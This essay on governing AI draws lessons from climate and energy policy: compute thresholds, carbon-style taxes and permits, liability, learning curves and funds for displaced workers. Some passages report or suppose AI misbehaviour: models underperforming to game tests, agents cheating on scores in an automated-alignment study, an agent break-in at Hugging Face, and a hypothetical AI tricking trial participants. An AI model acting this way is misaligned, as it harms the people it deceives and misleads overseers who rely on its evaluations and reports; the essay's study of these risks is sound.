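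Existing law partly provides for this. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the European limit when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, although the figure was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. In California, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

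### Splitting the work, or moving it

A developer can also stay under a limit by splitting the work, for example by renting half its chips from one cloud company and half from another, so that neither sees a run large enough to report. The proposed fix is modelled on money-laundering rules that require banks to identify their customers. Cloud companies would identify anyone who rents a large amount of compute, and a regulator could add up the totals. Europe would need help from other countries, since about 75% of data centres are outside it.

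Dividing the work between models is harder to police. A large model can write practice material for a small one, which then picks up some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. Counting the large model's compute towards the small one's total is difficult, even if it seems fair. Developers may generate a hundred answers to keep one, and Erben and colleagues mention a training dataset built with 17 different models, many of whose makers had never disclosed their compute. They would count all computing that directly adjusts the final model's parameters, and leave out general-purpose material that other models wrote. This rule is workable, but developers could still use such material to train a small model without reporting the compute that produced it. Regulators could partly address this by investigating any model that performs much better than its reported compute would suggest, though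 they would also end up investigating developers who were merely efficient.

California closes a simpler loophole by counting the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an existing model. The European guidelines are more lenient. They normally treat a company that adapts someone else's model as its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

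Computing also leaks out of the measure when it moves from training to use. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering, and extra computing at that stage can make up for a smaller model. Training compute then understates what the model can do. Erben and colleagues would not add this computing to the total, because customers do much of it after the developer has finished. European law handles the problem better by letting the Commission designate a model for its capabilities, whatever its training compute. But the Commission must then rely on tests, which come late and which a developer can game by making a model underperform.

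For cumulative harms, the compute used to run models may be more relevant than the compute used to train them. The number of clerks a model replaces depends on how much work it does, and hardly at all on its training compute. Most AI computing already goes into running models, and large operators are as visible as large trainers. But a single copy needs only a few dozen chips or fewer, so this measure would miss someone running a stolen model.

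### What an electricity meter can add

These counts all depend partly on what developers and cloud companies choose to report. Electricity use provides an independent check, because a utility knows how much power a site draws and has no stake in how the owner describes it. Some people who work on AI safety propose that utilities share this information, and that owners of very large sites be asked to declare what they plan to run before they get a grid connection.

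There are precedents for requiring data centres to report their energy use and for penalising customers who misstate what their computers are for. European rules require data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year, and a 25-megawatt cluster is 50 times that threshold. Québec's public utility has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining, and a customer who requests a connection for another purpose and then mines can face extra costs.

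A power reading is good for finding large sites and catching implausible claims. The 25-megawatt cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under five months, so a report of that total after six weeks would be implausible, as would a report of a tiny total after a year at full power. Erben and colleagues suggest this cross-check, and the AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy used in training. But the reading gives only an upper bound on computation. Newer chips do more with each kilowatt-hour, many data centres mix AI with ordinary computing, and power use measured at the substation looks much the same whether a model is being trained or run. Yearly reports would also arrive long after a 100-day training run had ended.

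Off-grid generation weakens the check further. A company with its own gas turbines may never ask the utility for the extra power, and strict conditions on grid connections would give it another reason to install them. The turbines could still be detected, since they need fuel, usually need an air permit, and give off heat. In 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and reported 33 turbines running, when the company had applied for permits for 15. A scheme that relied only on grid meters would have missed them, because the information was with the air-quality regulator and the gas supplier rather than the utility.

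## Can taxes, permits or liability change developers' incentives?

Economists usually recommend putting a price on pollution, so that whoever burns fuel also pays for the harm. Several recent proposals would do the same for AI, and a few economists have modelled when that would help.

### Two ways to price a harm

In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing harmful activities. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to other people. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm, the tax is $100 a tonne. A factory that can avoid emitting a tonne for $70 will do so, because that is cheaper than paying the tax. A factory that would have to spend $130 will pay the tax and keep emitting, which is the better outcome because avoiding that tonne would cost more than the harm it would prevent. To set the tax, the government has to know the harm per tonne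 but not what each factory would spend to avoid it.

Under cap-and-trade, the government fixes total emissions instead. It issues a limited number of permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions, and lets firms buy and sell them. Suppose two companies each hold one permit too few, and cutting a tonne costs the first company $20 and the second $80. The first can cut two tonnes for $40 and sell its spare permit to the second for $50. If each company had cut one tonne itself, emissions would have fallen by the same amount, but the total cost would have been $100 instead of $40, and each company would have been $30 worse off.

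A tax sets the price of emitting, and firms then decide how much to emit. A cap limits total emissions and lets the market set the price. A government that knew exactly how much it would cost to cut emissions could get the same result with either one.

### Weitzman's rule

Governments don't know that cost in advance. In 1974 the American economist Martin Weitzman worked out which instrument does better when they have to choose anyway. The advantage of a tax over a cap, Δ, is

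Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how fast the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as firms cut more, and b is how fast the harm from one more tonne rises as firms emit more. The variance σ² measures how far the cost of cutting may differ from the government's estimate. Because only c − b can be negative, a tax is better when c is larger than b, and a cap is better when b is larger.

As an example with invented figures, suppose c is $2 a tonne for every million tonnes cut, and cutting is equally likely to cost $10 a tonne more or $10 a tonne less than expected. Then σ² is 100.

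| | Each tonne does the same harm (b = 0) | Harm climbs steeply near a threshold (b = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Best change in the cut when costs surprise | 5 million tonnes | 1 million tonnes |
| Change under a tax | 5 million tonnes | 5 million tonnes |
| Change under a cap | None | None |
| Advantage of the tax | $25 million | −$75 million |

A tax lets firms cut emissions less when cutting is expensive, which makes sense if every tonne does the same harm. Near a threshold, however, five million extra tonnes could be disastrous, and a cap prevents them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain the case for limiting quantities in similar terms: when the cost of cutting rises slowly, a small error in the price causes a large change in the quantity.

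Warming depends on emissions built up over many decades, so the harm from each tonne barely changes with how much is emitted in a given year. This is why many economists prefer a carbon tax to a cap. Among AI harms, the loss of tax revenue and local spending when firms replace clerks with AI comes closest to this pattern, at least over a year or two. A cap would suit a harm that appears suddenly at some level of activity. For instance, models above some level of capability may be able to build their successors without human help. If so, the first step past that level matters far more than the steps before it.

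But nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and this weakens the case for a cap. If it is equally likely to be anywhere within a wide range, each step within that range adds the same expected harm, so b, the slope of marginal harm, is zero. Weitzman's formula also covers only uncertainty about the cost of restraint. Uncertainty about the harm affects a tax and a cap equally, so it drops out of the comparison unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the cost. Most of the argument about AI is over the harm, so the formula is less useful for choosing between a tax and a cap there than it is for carbon.

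### What happened to Europe's carbon permits

The European Union opened the first large carbon market in 2005. It now covers about 10,000 power stations and factories, as well as flights within Europe and, since 2024, shipping.

Governments began by giving away too many permits. They issued about 2.1 billion for 2005, but the first verified figures, published in April 2006, put emissions at only about 2 billion tonnes. The permit price, which had been around €30, halved within days and was close to zero by the end of 2007, partly because firms couldn't keep their permits for the next trading period. A recession then cut industrial output while the supply of permits stayed the same. By 2013 firms held about 2 billion surplus permits, more than a year's emissions, and the price fell below €5.

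The EU then delayed the sale of 900 million permits between 2014 and 2016. Since 2019, a reserve has automatically taken permits off the market when the surplus is large. A 2023 law made the cap fall faster, by 4.3% a year instead of 2.2%. The price of a permit briefly passed €100 in February 2023.

According to the European Commission, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about 47% below their 2005 level in 2023, and about 50% below it in 2024. Permits were only part of the reason, because subsidies also made wind and solar power cheaper and recessions closed factories. In 2020 the political scientists Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that emissions between 2008 and 2016 were more than a billion tonnes lower than they would have been without the market. That was 3.8% of the EU's total emissions over those years, even though permits were cheap for most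 of that time. So the market reduced emissions even with a badly set cap, but it took about 14 years to get a mechanism that could correct the surplus of permits. During those years regulators at least had accurate figures for emissions.

### Permits for training runs

Joel Christoph proposed a similar market for AI in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for them. Developers would need permits for each run. Independent evaluators would adjust the number, so that a developer with strong safeguards needed fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

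In an invented example, a training run needs 60 permits with strong safeguards and 150 with weak ones, and each permit costs $1 million. Strong safeguards therefore save the developer $90 million in permits. A developer that cares nothing for safety will still adopt them if they cost $50 million, but will keep the weak ones and buy the extra permits if they cost $120 million. A developer that finds a cheaper way to make models safe keeps the savings, which a fixed rule would not offer.

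But the incentive depends on the price of a permit, which is set by supply and demand, not by how much harm a run may do. If the regulator issued too many permits, as European governments did with carbon permits, and the price fell to $10,000, the same safeguards would be worth only $0.9 million. A minimum auction price, which California uses for its carbon permits, would help.

With this adjustment, the cap no longer sets a single limit on compute. With 6,000 permits, developers could carry out 40 of these runs with weak safeguards or 100 with strong ones. The cap still limits risk if a run with strong safeguards carries only 40% of the risk of a run with weak ones. If evaluators overrate the safeguards, the scheme permits more training and more danger. Christoph compares the adjustment to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Before 2008, those rules required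 little capital for mortgage securities with top grades from rating agencies, and many of those grades were wrong.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs its permits before training but evaluators can't test the model until afterwards. A deposit might solve this. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) suggests that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if a model causes no safety problems for a set period, much as shoppers pay a deposit on bottles. After a year of a bottle deposit scheme in Michigan, people returned 95% of bottles. In the example, every developer could hand over 150 permits at the start and recover up to 90 once evaluators had tested the safeguards.

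A permit market for frontier AI would have only a handful of participants, compared with thousands in Europe's carbon market. The richest developer could buy up permits to keep rivals from training, which would raise its profits without making anything safer. The regulator could limit how many permits each company may hold, but that would make the market less flexible.

Christoph acknowledges that compute isn't the same as harm, and that developers may split their runs to stay below the limit. He sees these as design problems because he thinks imperfect pricing is better than none. One of the economic models below suggests otherwise.

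### Charging for use instead of training

Bornstein and Bedi also want cap-and-trade for AI, but for a different purpose. They leave training alone, because they think a cap on it would harm research, and regulate inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Their aims are to reduce emissions and to help universities and small companies compete. Each company would receive free allowances of electricity according to

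allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power that a reasonably efficient company would need for each operation. The regulator can use the assistance factor to favour or penalise a company, for example by favouring those that use clean energy and penalising those that use dirty energy. A company that uses less power than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances.

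To show that tradable allowances reduce computing, Bornstein and Bedi assume that a company doing x operations loses 1/xᵏ in quality and pays a for each operation. The company does best when x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, then a + b replaces a in this formula. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company halves its computing, from x = 1 to x = 0.5.

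The algebra is right, but the effect on computing comes entirely from the permit price. The number of allowances a company receives affects whether it buys or sells them and how much money it makes, but not how many operations it performs. A tax of b would have the same effect on computing. The model also holds the company's allowances fixed, while the proposed formula gives it more as its output grows. A company that doubled its operations would eventually get twice the allowances, so total computing could keep rising. The proposal is best understood as a reward for using less electricity per operation, and it gives developers no reason to make an AI model less dangerous.

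Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that many AI companies already bill for. A company would owe the government where each customer lives a percentage of what it charges that customer, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too. The researchers hope to replace the income tax revenue that governments will lose if AI takes over people's work.

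Tokens are hard to audit. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on how a given model divides up text, and some models produce long hidden reasoning before they answer. A company might overstate its tokens to customers and understate them to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues suggest three remedies, to be tried in turn:

1. The cloud company that runs the model checks the count against its own records.
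2. If that fails, the tax office charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect the model's internal workings.

They acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two remedies, so for now a token tax would depend on the most intrusive one. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid the tax unless governments tracked the chips.

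Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations because tokens track economic value more closely. If a developer generates the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations halves even though the text is worth just as much. But the tax Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage of the bill, so it would also halve if competition led the developer to halve its price. Only a fixed charge per token would avoid this.

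A larger problem with the proposed token tax is that it would apply only to final consumers and exempt businesses that buy AI as an input. Exempting business inputs is standard advice for consumption taxes because it avoids discouraging investment. But an employer who replaces a clerk with an AI system would then pay no tax on the tokens the system uses. The tax might therefore raise money to help people who lose their jobs, but it would do little to slow the losses.

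| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | Irwin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | High-stakes training | Running models | Sales to final users |
| What the government sets | Total permits, adjusted for risk | A benchmark for efficiency | A tax rate |
| Main aim | Safer frontier models | Lower emissions and more competition | Public revenue |
| How a company can pay less | Better safeguards | Less electricity per operation | Fewer or cheaper tokens |

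Only Christoph's scheme is meant to prevent catastrophes, and it is the one that needs the most difficult measurement.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

A Pigouvian tax can fail even if the government observes the harm perfectly. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can release an AI system immediately or first test it on a limited number of people. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society.

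Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from releasing an AI system. The regulator believes there is a 10% chance that the system will cause $5 billion in harm, an expected $500 million. The developer puts the chance at 1%, an expected $50 million. The developer will release the system if the government taxes the harm after it happens, since it expects to pay only $50 million, but not if the government charges the $500 million in advance.

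An advance tax doesn't lead to the right amount of testing, even though it seems the better option. Optimistic developers overrate the value of a test because they expect it to go well, so they test the system on too many people. To correct this, the government would have to adjust each developer's tax to what that developer privately believes. Optimists would pay more, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be worried.

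Even when everyone agrees about the risk, limited liability makes a tax charged after harm occurs too weak. A company that can't pay more than it earns from sales ignores any harm beyond that amount. A tax charged in advance still leads the company to the right decision about the final release, but the company again tests on too many people.

In the model, the solution is for the regulator to control quantities directly. It decides how many people may take part in the test, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal based on the results. This achieves the best outcome for society whatever the developer believes. A tax could do the same only if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the plan, which would effectively be a ban.

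The result depends on being able to withdraw a system after the test, so it does not apply to models with published weights. The economic model also uses society's beliefs as the standard, so if the developer is right about the risk, the regulator will block useful products. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), let the developer choose how novel to make its system as well. Approval then no longer guaranteed the best outcome, because the developer could pick the wrong degree of novelty before the regulator saw anything.

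### Should adoption be slower, and in which sectors?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), models a government that can watch a new technology spread through the whole economy. Each sector chooses between the new technology, which improves faster, and an old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if so, some of the sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Gradual adoption is best in this model because it limits how many sectors could get stuck with the new technology while society learns whether it is disastrous.

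In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, the average wait is 20 years. Half the sectors can't switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. Adoption across all sectors should ideally take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's power.

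Private firms adopt too fast, since they count only their own losses. The tax that corrects this in a given sector is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

In this formula, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. Q measures how good the new technology is, and g is how fast it grows. The damage to society is δQ, of which the firm bears γQ, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. With the figures above, a discount rate of 4% and damage to outsiders of twice the sector's output, the tax rises from about 71% of output when g is 2.6% to five times output, more than any firm could pay, when g is 3.8%.

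This sensitivity is a reason not to take any particular number seriously. The tax grows without limit as g approaches ρ because the model assumes that damage grows forever at the same rate as the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman also say the figures are hugely uncertain.

Acemoglu and Lensman's point about the order of adoption holds up better. A single tax rate for the whole economy delays every firm, but the firms with the least to lose themselves still adopt first, and they may be the ones that do the most harm to others. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, for example, while the damage falls on voters. A uniform tax can't make such a company adopt last. A different tax for each sector could, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler policy is to bar the new technology from only the most dangerous sectors until enough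 years have passed without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this policy always beats doing nothing in their model, and that combining it with a uniform tax works better than either alone. The EU's list of high-risk uses is a milder real example, since it sets conditions on those uses instead of barring them.

The model assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors adopt AI. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2024 that if people discover AI's harms by using it, faster adoption may be better, provided they can reverse it. His argument is plausible for faults in customer service, which appear within weeks, but weak for uses that a country couldn't easily give up.

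### Does dearer compute make AI safer?

Both a tax on compute and a cap on it would make compute more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what that would do to a race in which developers divide their compute between performance and safety. Performance improves a developer's chance of winning, while safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. They assume that

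performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

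If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and safety starts at 9, this doubling lowers safety to about 6.4 when θ is 2 (an 86% chance of avoiding a disaster) and raises it to about 10.7 when θ is 0.5 (a 91% chance). Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise developers also spend less on safety, and a disaster becomes more likely. They base this finding on many numerical cases and do not claim a general proof.

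Imperfect pricing isn't always better than none. A compute tax would help if capable systems are much harder to control, as many safety researchers fear, but it could do harm if the same work makes a model both useful and safe. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models.

Selective discounts are also risky. A subsidy large enough to put one developer far ahead makes everyone safer in the model, because the leader no longer has to hurry. A modest subsidy can have the opposite effect by pushing its rivals to cut corners, even when the developer that receives it is somewhat more careful than they are. (The result about large subsidies assumes that winning is worth the same however good the winner's system is.)

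Christoph's permits differ from both policies because any developer can get the discount by improving its safeguards. Jensen and colleagues mention a bargain like this, with cheaper compute in return for a commitment to safety, as a subject for future research. It looks more promising than a flat tax because it lowers costs only for careful developers. But its success would depend on evaluators who can recognise a safe run.

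### Making developers pay afterwards

Liability avoids the need to price every training run in advance. Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them, even without a contract. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares AI with climate change to explain why this could work. A tax suits carbon dioxide better because economists can estimate how much danger each tonne adds, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The danger added by one AI training run is hard to estimate, but an injury is easier to trace to the system that caused it.

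Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it has been. Under negligence, the more usual rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which in practice means established precautions. Strict liability would give developers a reason to invent better precautions, without the government having to know what those are.

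A company can't pay for a catastrophe, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would want the developer to spend up to $10 billion on removing the risk. But a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, and it has a reason to spend only a twentieth of what society would want. Insurance hardly narrows the gap. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil said that policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. A 0.1% chance of paying out $10 billion adds only $10 million to the expected payment.

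Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. It therefore adds $20 million per victim in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. The company can afford this bill, and the prospect of paying one like it would make other developers more careful.

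The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is close to the sort of case Weil has in mind. A jury would have to decide how likely such agents had been to do something much worse. That would be hard, but Weil replies that any regulator has to make a similar estimate before anyone has seen how the system fails.

A more serious problem is that some dangerous systems never produce a near miss. A developer deciding whether to go ahead will multiply the punitive damages by the chance of having to pay them. If only one in ten systems as risky as the one in the drug trial ended up in court, the expected bill would be $200 million instead of $2 billion. To bring it back to $2 billion, courts would have to award $20 billion, which would bankrupt many companies. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that.

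American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. In the drug trial, they are 200 times the compensation. State courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, and legislators could do it faster, but the limit on the ratio comes from the Constitution.

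Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. By his account, they argue that tort law can't deal adequately with very large harms, that it develops too slowly, and that some developers will continue despite the risk of being sued. They also worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that officials know too little about frontier AI to write better rules. If AI also benefits outsiders, he would rather subsidise those benefits directly.

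The critics have a stronger case about developers who misjudge the risk. Liability works like a tax charged after the harm occurs, so it has the weakness that Guerreiro and colleagues identified, that optimistic developers expect never to pay. Liability also misses some indirect harms. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights and this pushes a rival into releasing something dangerous too early, no court would hold the first company responsible. Weil concedes this and accepts that published models may need direct regulation. He also doubts that companies could protect their models against hackers working for a foreign state, however much liability they faced.

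To deal with overconfident developers, he would require them to buy more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, couldn't release its model. The insurer would have money at stake and no reason to share the developer's enthusiasm. But this also turns liability into a form of licensing, with insurers in place of officials, and an insurer's losses are capped as well. A company that has sold a $10 billion policy loses the same amount whether the harm is $20 billion or $10 trillion, so it has a strong incentive to check for ordinary disasters but little incentive to check for much larger ones.

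## What won support for energy and climate policy?

Taxes, permits and liability rules all need a legislature to pass them and later governments to keep them. Both have proved difficult for carbon pricing. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, but they cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, double that of a decade ago. Canada returned most of the money from its fuel charge to households, yet abolished the charge in April 2025. Carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% that year, largely because of Canada's repeal, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

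A carbon price makes driving and heating more expensive straight away, while most of its benefit goes to people in other countries or later decades. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, credits most climate progress to a messy collection of subsidies, efficiency standards, research grants and rebates, whose greatest success was making solar power cheap.

### How solar panels became cheap

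In 2000, Germany passed an influential law that guaranteed people who generated solar power a fixed price for 20 years, well above the market rate, and spread the cost over everyone's electricity bills. More people bought panels, manufacturers built larger factories, and panel prices fell.

The pattern is known as Wright's law, after an aerospace engineer who described it in 1936:

cost after n doublings = first cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

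Here n is the number of times cumulative output has doubled, and r is the learning rate, the share by which each doubling cuts the cost. If r is 20%, ten doublings cut the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its initial level. Ten doublings also require cumulative output to grow about a thousandfold.

Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that the price of solar panels fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt between 1976 and 2019, while total capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to almost 580,000, or nearly 21 doublings. The average learning rate, meaning the fall in price with each doubling of capacity, is 20.2% across many studies. These figures imply a rate nearer 24%, since at 20% the price in 2019 would have been about $1. Most products, including bicycles and fridges, don't follow this pattern.

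Falling prices also increase sales, so a link between rising production and falling costs doesn't by itself prove that production makes things cheaper. Economists have tested this with weapons from the Second World War, when governments bought more because of the war, not the price. Costs fell faster as production rose, then more slowly once demand shrank.

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) breaks the cost of a solar panel into parts, such as silicon, other materials and the size of the factory, to explain why it fell from about $29 a watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012. Research contributed most to the fall, and larger factories became almost as important after 2001. In the paper's model, a factory ten times the size spends about 46% less per panel on labour, electricity and equipment. Learning through practice on the factory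 floor made little difference, despite the term "learning rate".

Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall in solar module costs to policies that expanded the market. This estimate is rough because they assume that companies did half of the research and that private research was as productive as public research. If private research had achieved nothing, the policies would still account for about a third of the fall.

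Solar power is now cheap enough to need less government support. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts its average cost at $44 per megawatt-hour, 89% less than in 2010. More than 90% of new large renewable projects undercut the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. Solar's cost did not fall in 2025, though, and part of the earlier drop came from oversupply, because Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, to near the cost of production.

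Low costs are also harder to reverse than a tax. In 2025 the United States restricted its tax credits for wind and solar power, but that couldn't undo the cost reductions from four decades of better manufacturing.

### Can safe AI become the cheaper choice?

A household can replace coal power with solar power and still run the same appliances. A developer that makes its model safer is still selling AI, but it also has to pay for testing, monitoring and security. Research can reduce these added costs towards zero, but a competitor that neglects safety can always save whatever remains. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* therefore doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI.

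A closer match from the energy sector is the scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. Even a cheap scrubber adds to the cost of electricity, so utilities mostly install them because of pollution rules. Cheaper scrubbers make such rules easier to pass, and cheaper safety methods could make AI rules easier to pass. The 2023 essay gives the example of watermarks that identify AI-generated content, which a government can require only once a reliable method exists.

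Some safety work pays for itself. A bank will pay more for an AI system that doesn't invent figures or obey instructions hidden in a customer's email. The bank gains much less from tests of whether the same system could help a stranger make a weapon.

AI itself may reduce the cost of safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of correcting ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

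1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
2. Another AI system checked the code for cheating, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests, and disqualified the method if the model's general abilities had clearly suffered.

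The score was the geometric mean, across tests, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Closing 81% of the gap on one test and 25% on another gives 45%, but closing 100% and 0% gives zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring the rest.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although this leaves out the cost of the chips used for training.

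The comparison favours the agents. Chen and colleagues note that the human researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to get lucky scores. They also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score. The work comes partly from Anthropic, which makes the model behind the agents.

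Work on a safety problem is harder to automate when there is no reliable test for success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI agent is trying to deceive them. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those signs reveal. Agents trained to win human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

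More evidence may not help if it all has the same flaw. Three tests with the same blind spot will miss a dangerous model as often as one test would, and agents built on the same model are likely to share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a company might release the model before that happens.

This argument is about future systems and is not a measurement, but it fits one choice Chen and colleagues made. They chose faults that already had tests, partly because human judgment would then matter less. AI is reducing the work needed to fix measurable faults, but it may do much less to show that a model has no others. Solar manufacturers had an easier task because anyone could check how many watts a panel produced and what it cost.

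### Compensating the people who bear the costs

Cheap solar power still left some people living next to large solar farms and others without their coal mining jobs. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, draws lessons for AI from how energy policy has treated these people.

It first suggests that developers consult local people and share the benefits with them. Coal, oil and gas often have strong support where companies extract them, despite the pollution, because they provide wages, payments to landowners and money for schools. Solar developers have learned to offer similar benefits. One large project in Indiana met strong opposition at first, but now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and rent, buys steel locally and lets animals graze beside its panels.

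AI companies need local consent for data centres. Resources magazine cites a report that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment in American data centres, though developers may yet spend much of that money. More than a dozen states have recently considered moratoria on new data centres, and there is a federal proposal for one too. The magazine advises against large tax breaks, which is especially important because a finished data centre employs few people for its size, so tax revenue may be the most valuable thing it can offer.

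But while a village that accepts a solar farm helps to replace coal, one that accepts a data centre helps AI to expand, whether or not the models are safe. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that obstruction now mostly holds back clean energy, while slowing AI can give safety research more time. Local opposition is a crude way to slow AI, because it targets the building and its effects on the neighbours, and a developer can train the same model elsewhere.

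The magazine's next model is the oil fund. Alaskans voted in 1976 to save part of their state's oil revenue in a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Norway's fund is worth about $2 trillion, and the government aims to spend only its expected return, about 3% a year. *Resources* suggests the United States could start a similar fund with a tax on tokens or changes to capital gains tax. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have called for such a fund.

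Oil suited this arrangement because it was publicly owned, very profitable and impossible to move. AI companies can shift profits between countries, and most of the major ones aren't profitable yet. An American fund would also need about $11 trillion to pay each of about 340 million people $1,000 a year from a 3% return. That is more than twice the value of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company. Norway's fund is worth roughly $350,000 per person partly because fewer than six million people share it. Governments could take shares in AI companies now, but the investment would pay off only if those companies become profitable.

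A fund would also give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow. Resources describes this as an advantage, since people might think of AI as a source of wealth and not just a threat to their jobs. But it could also make voters less willing to support limits on a dangerous model, much as Norway still drills for oil despite caring a good deal about the climate.

The magazine recommends making plans for workers before their jobs disappear. Germany did this in 2020, when it decided to close its coal plants by 2038. It promised coal regions up to €40 billion and offered older workers payments until they could draw a pension. The plan was expensive, but only about 20,000 people worked directly in brown coal, and the government knew where they were and roughly when their jobs would end.

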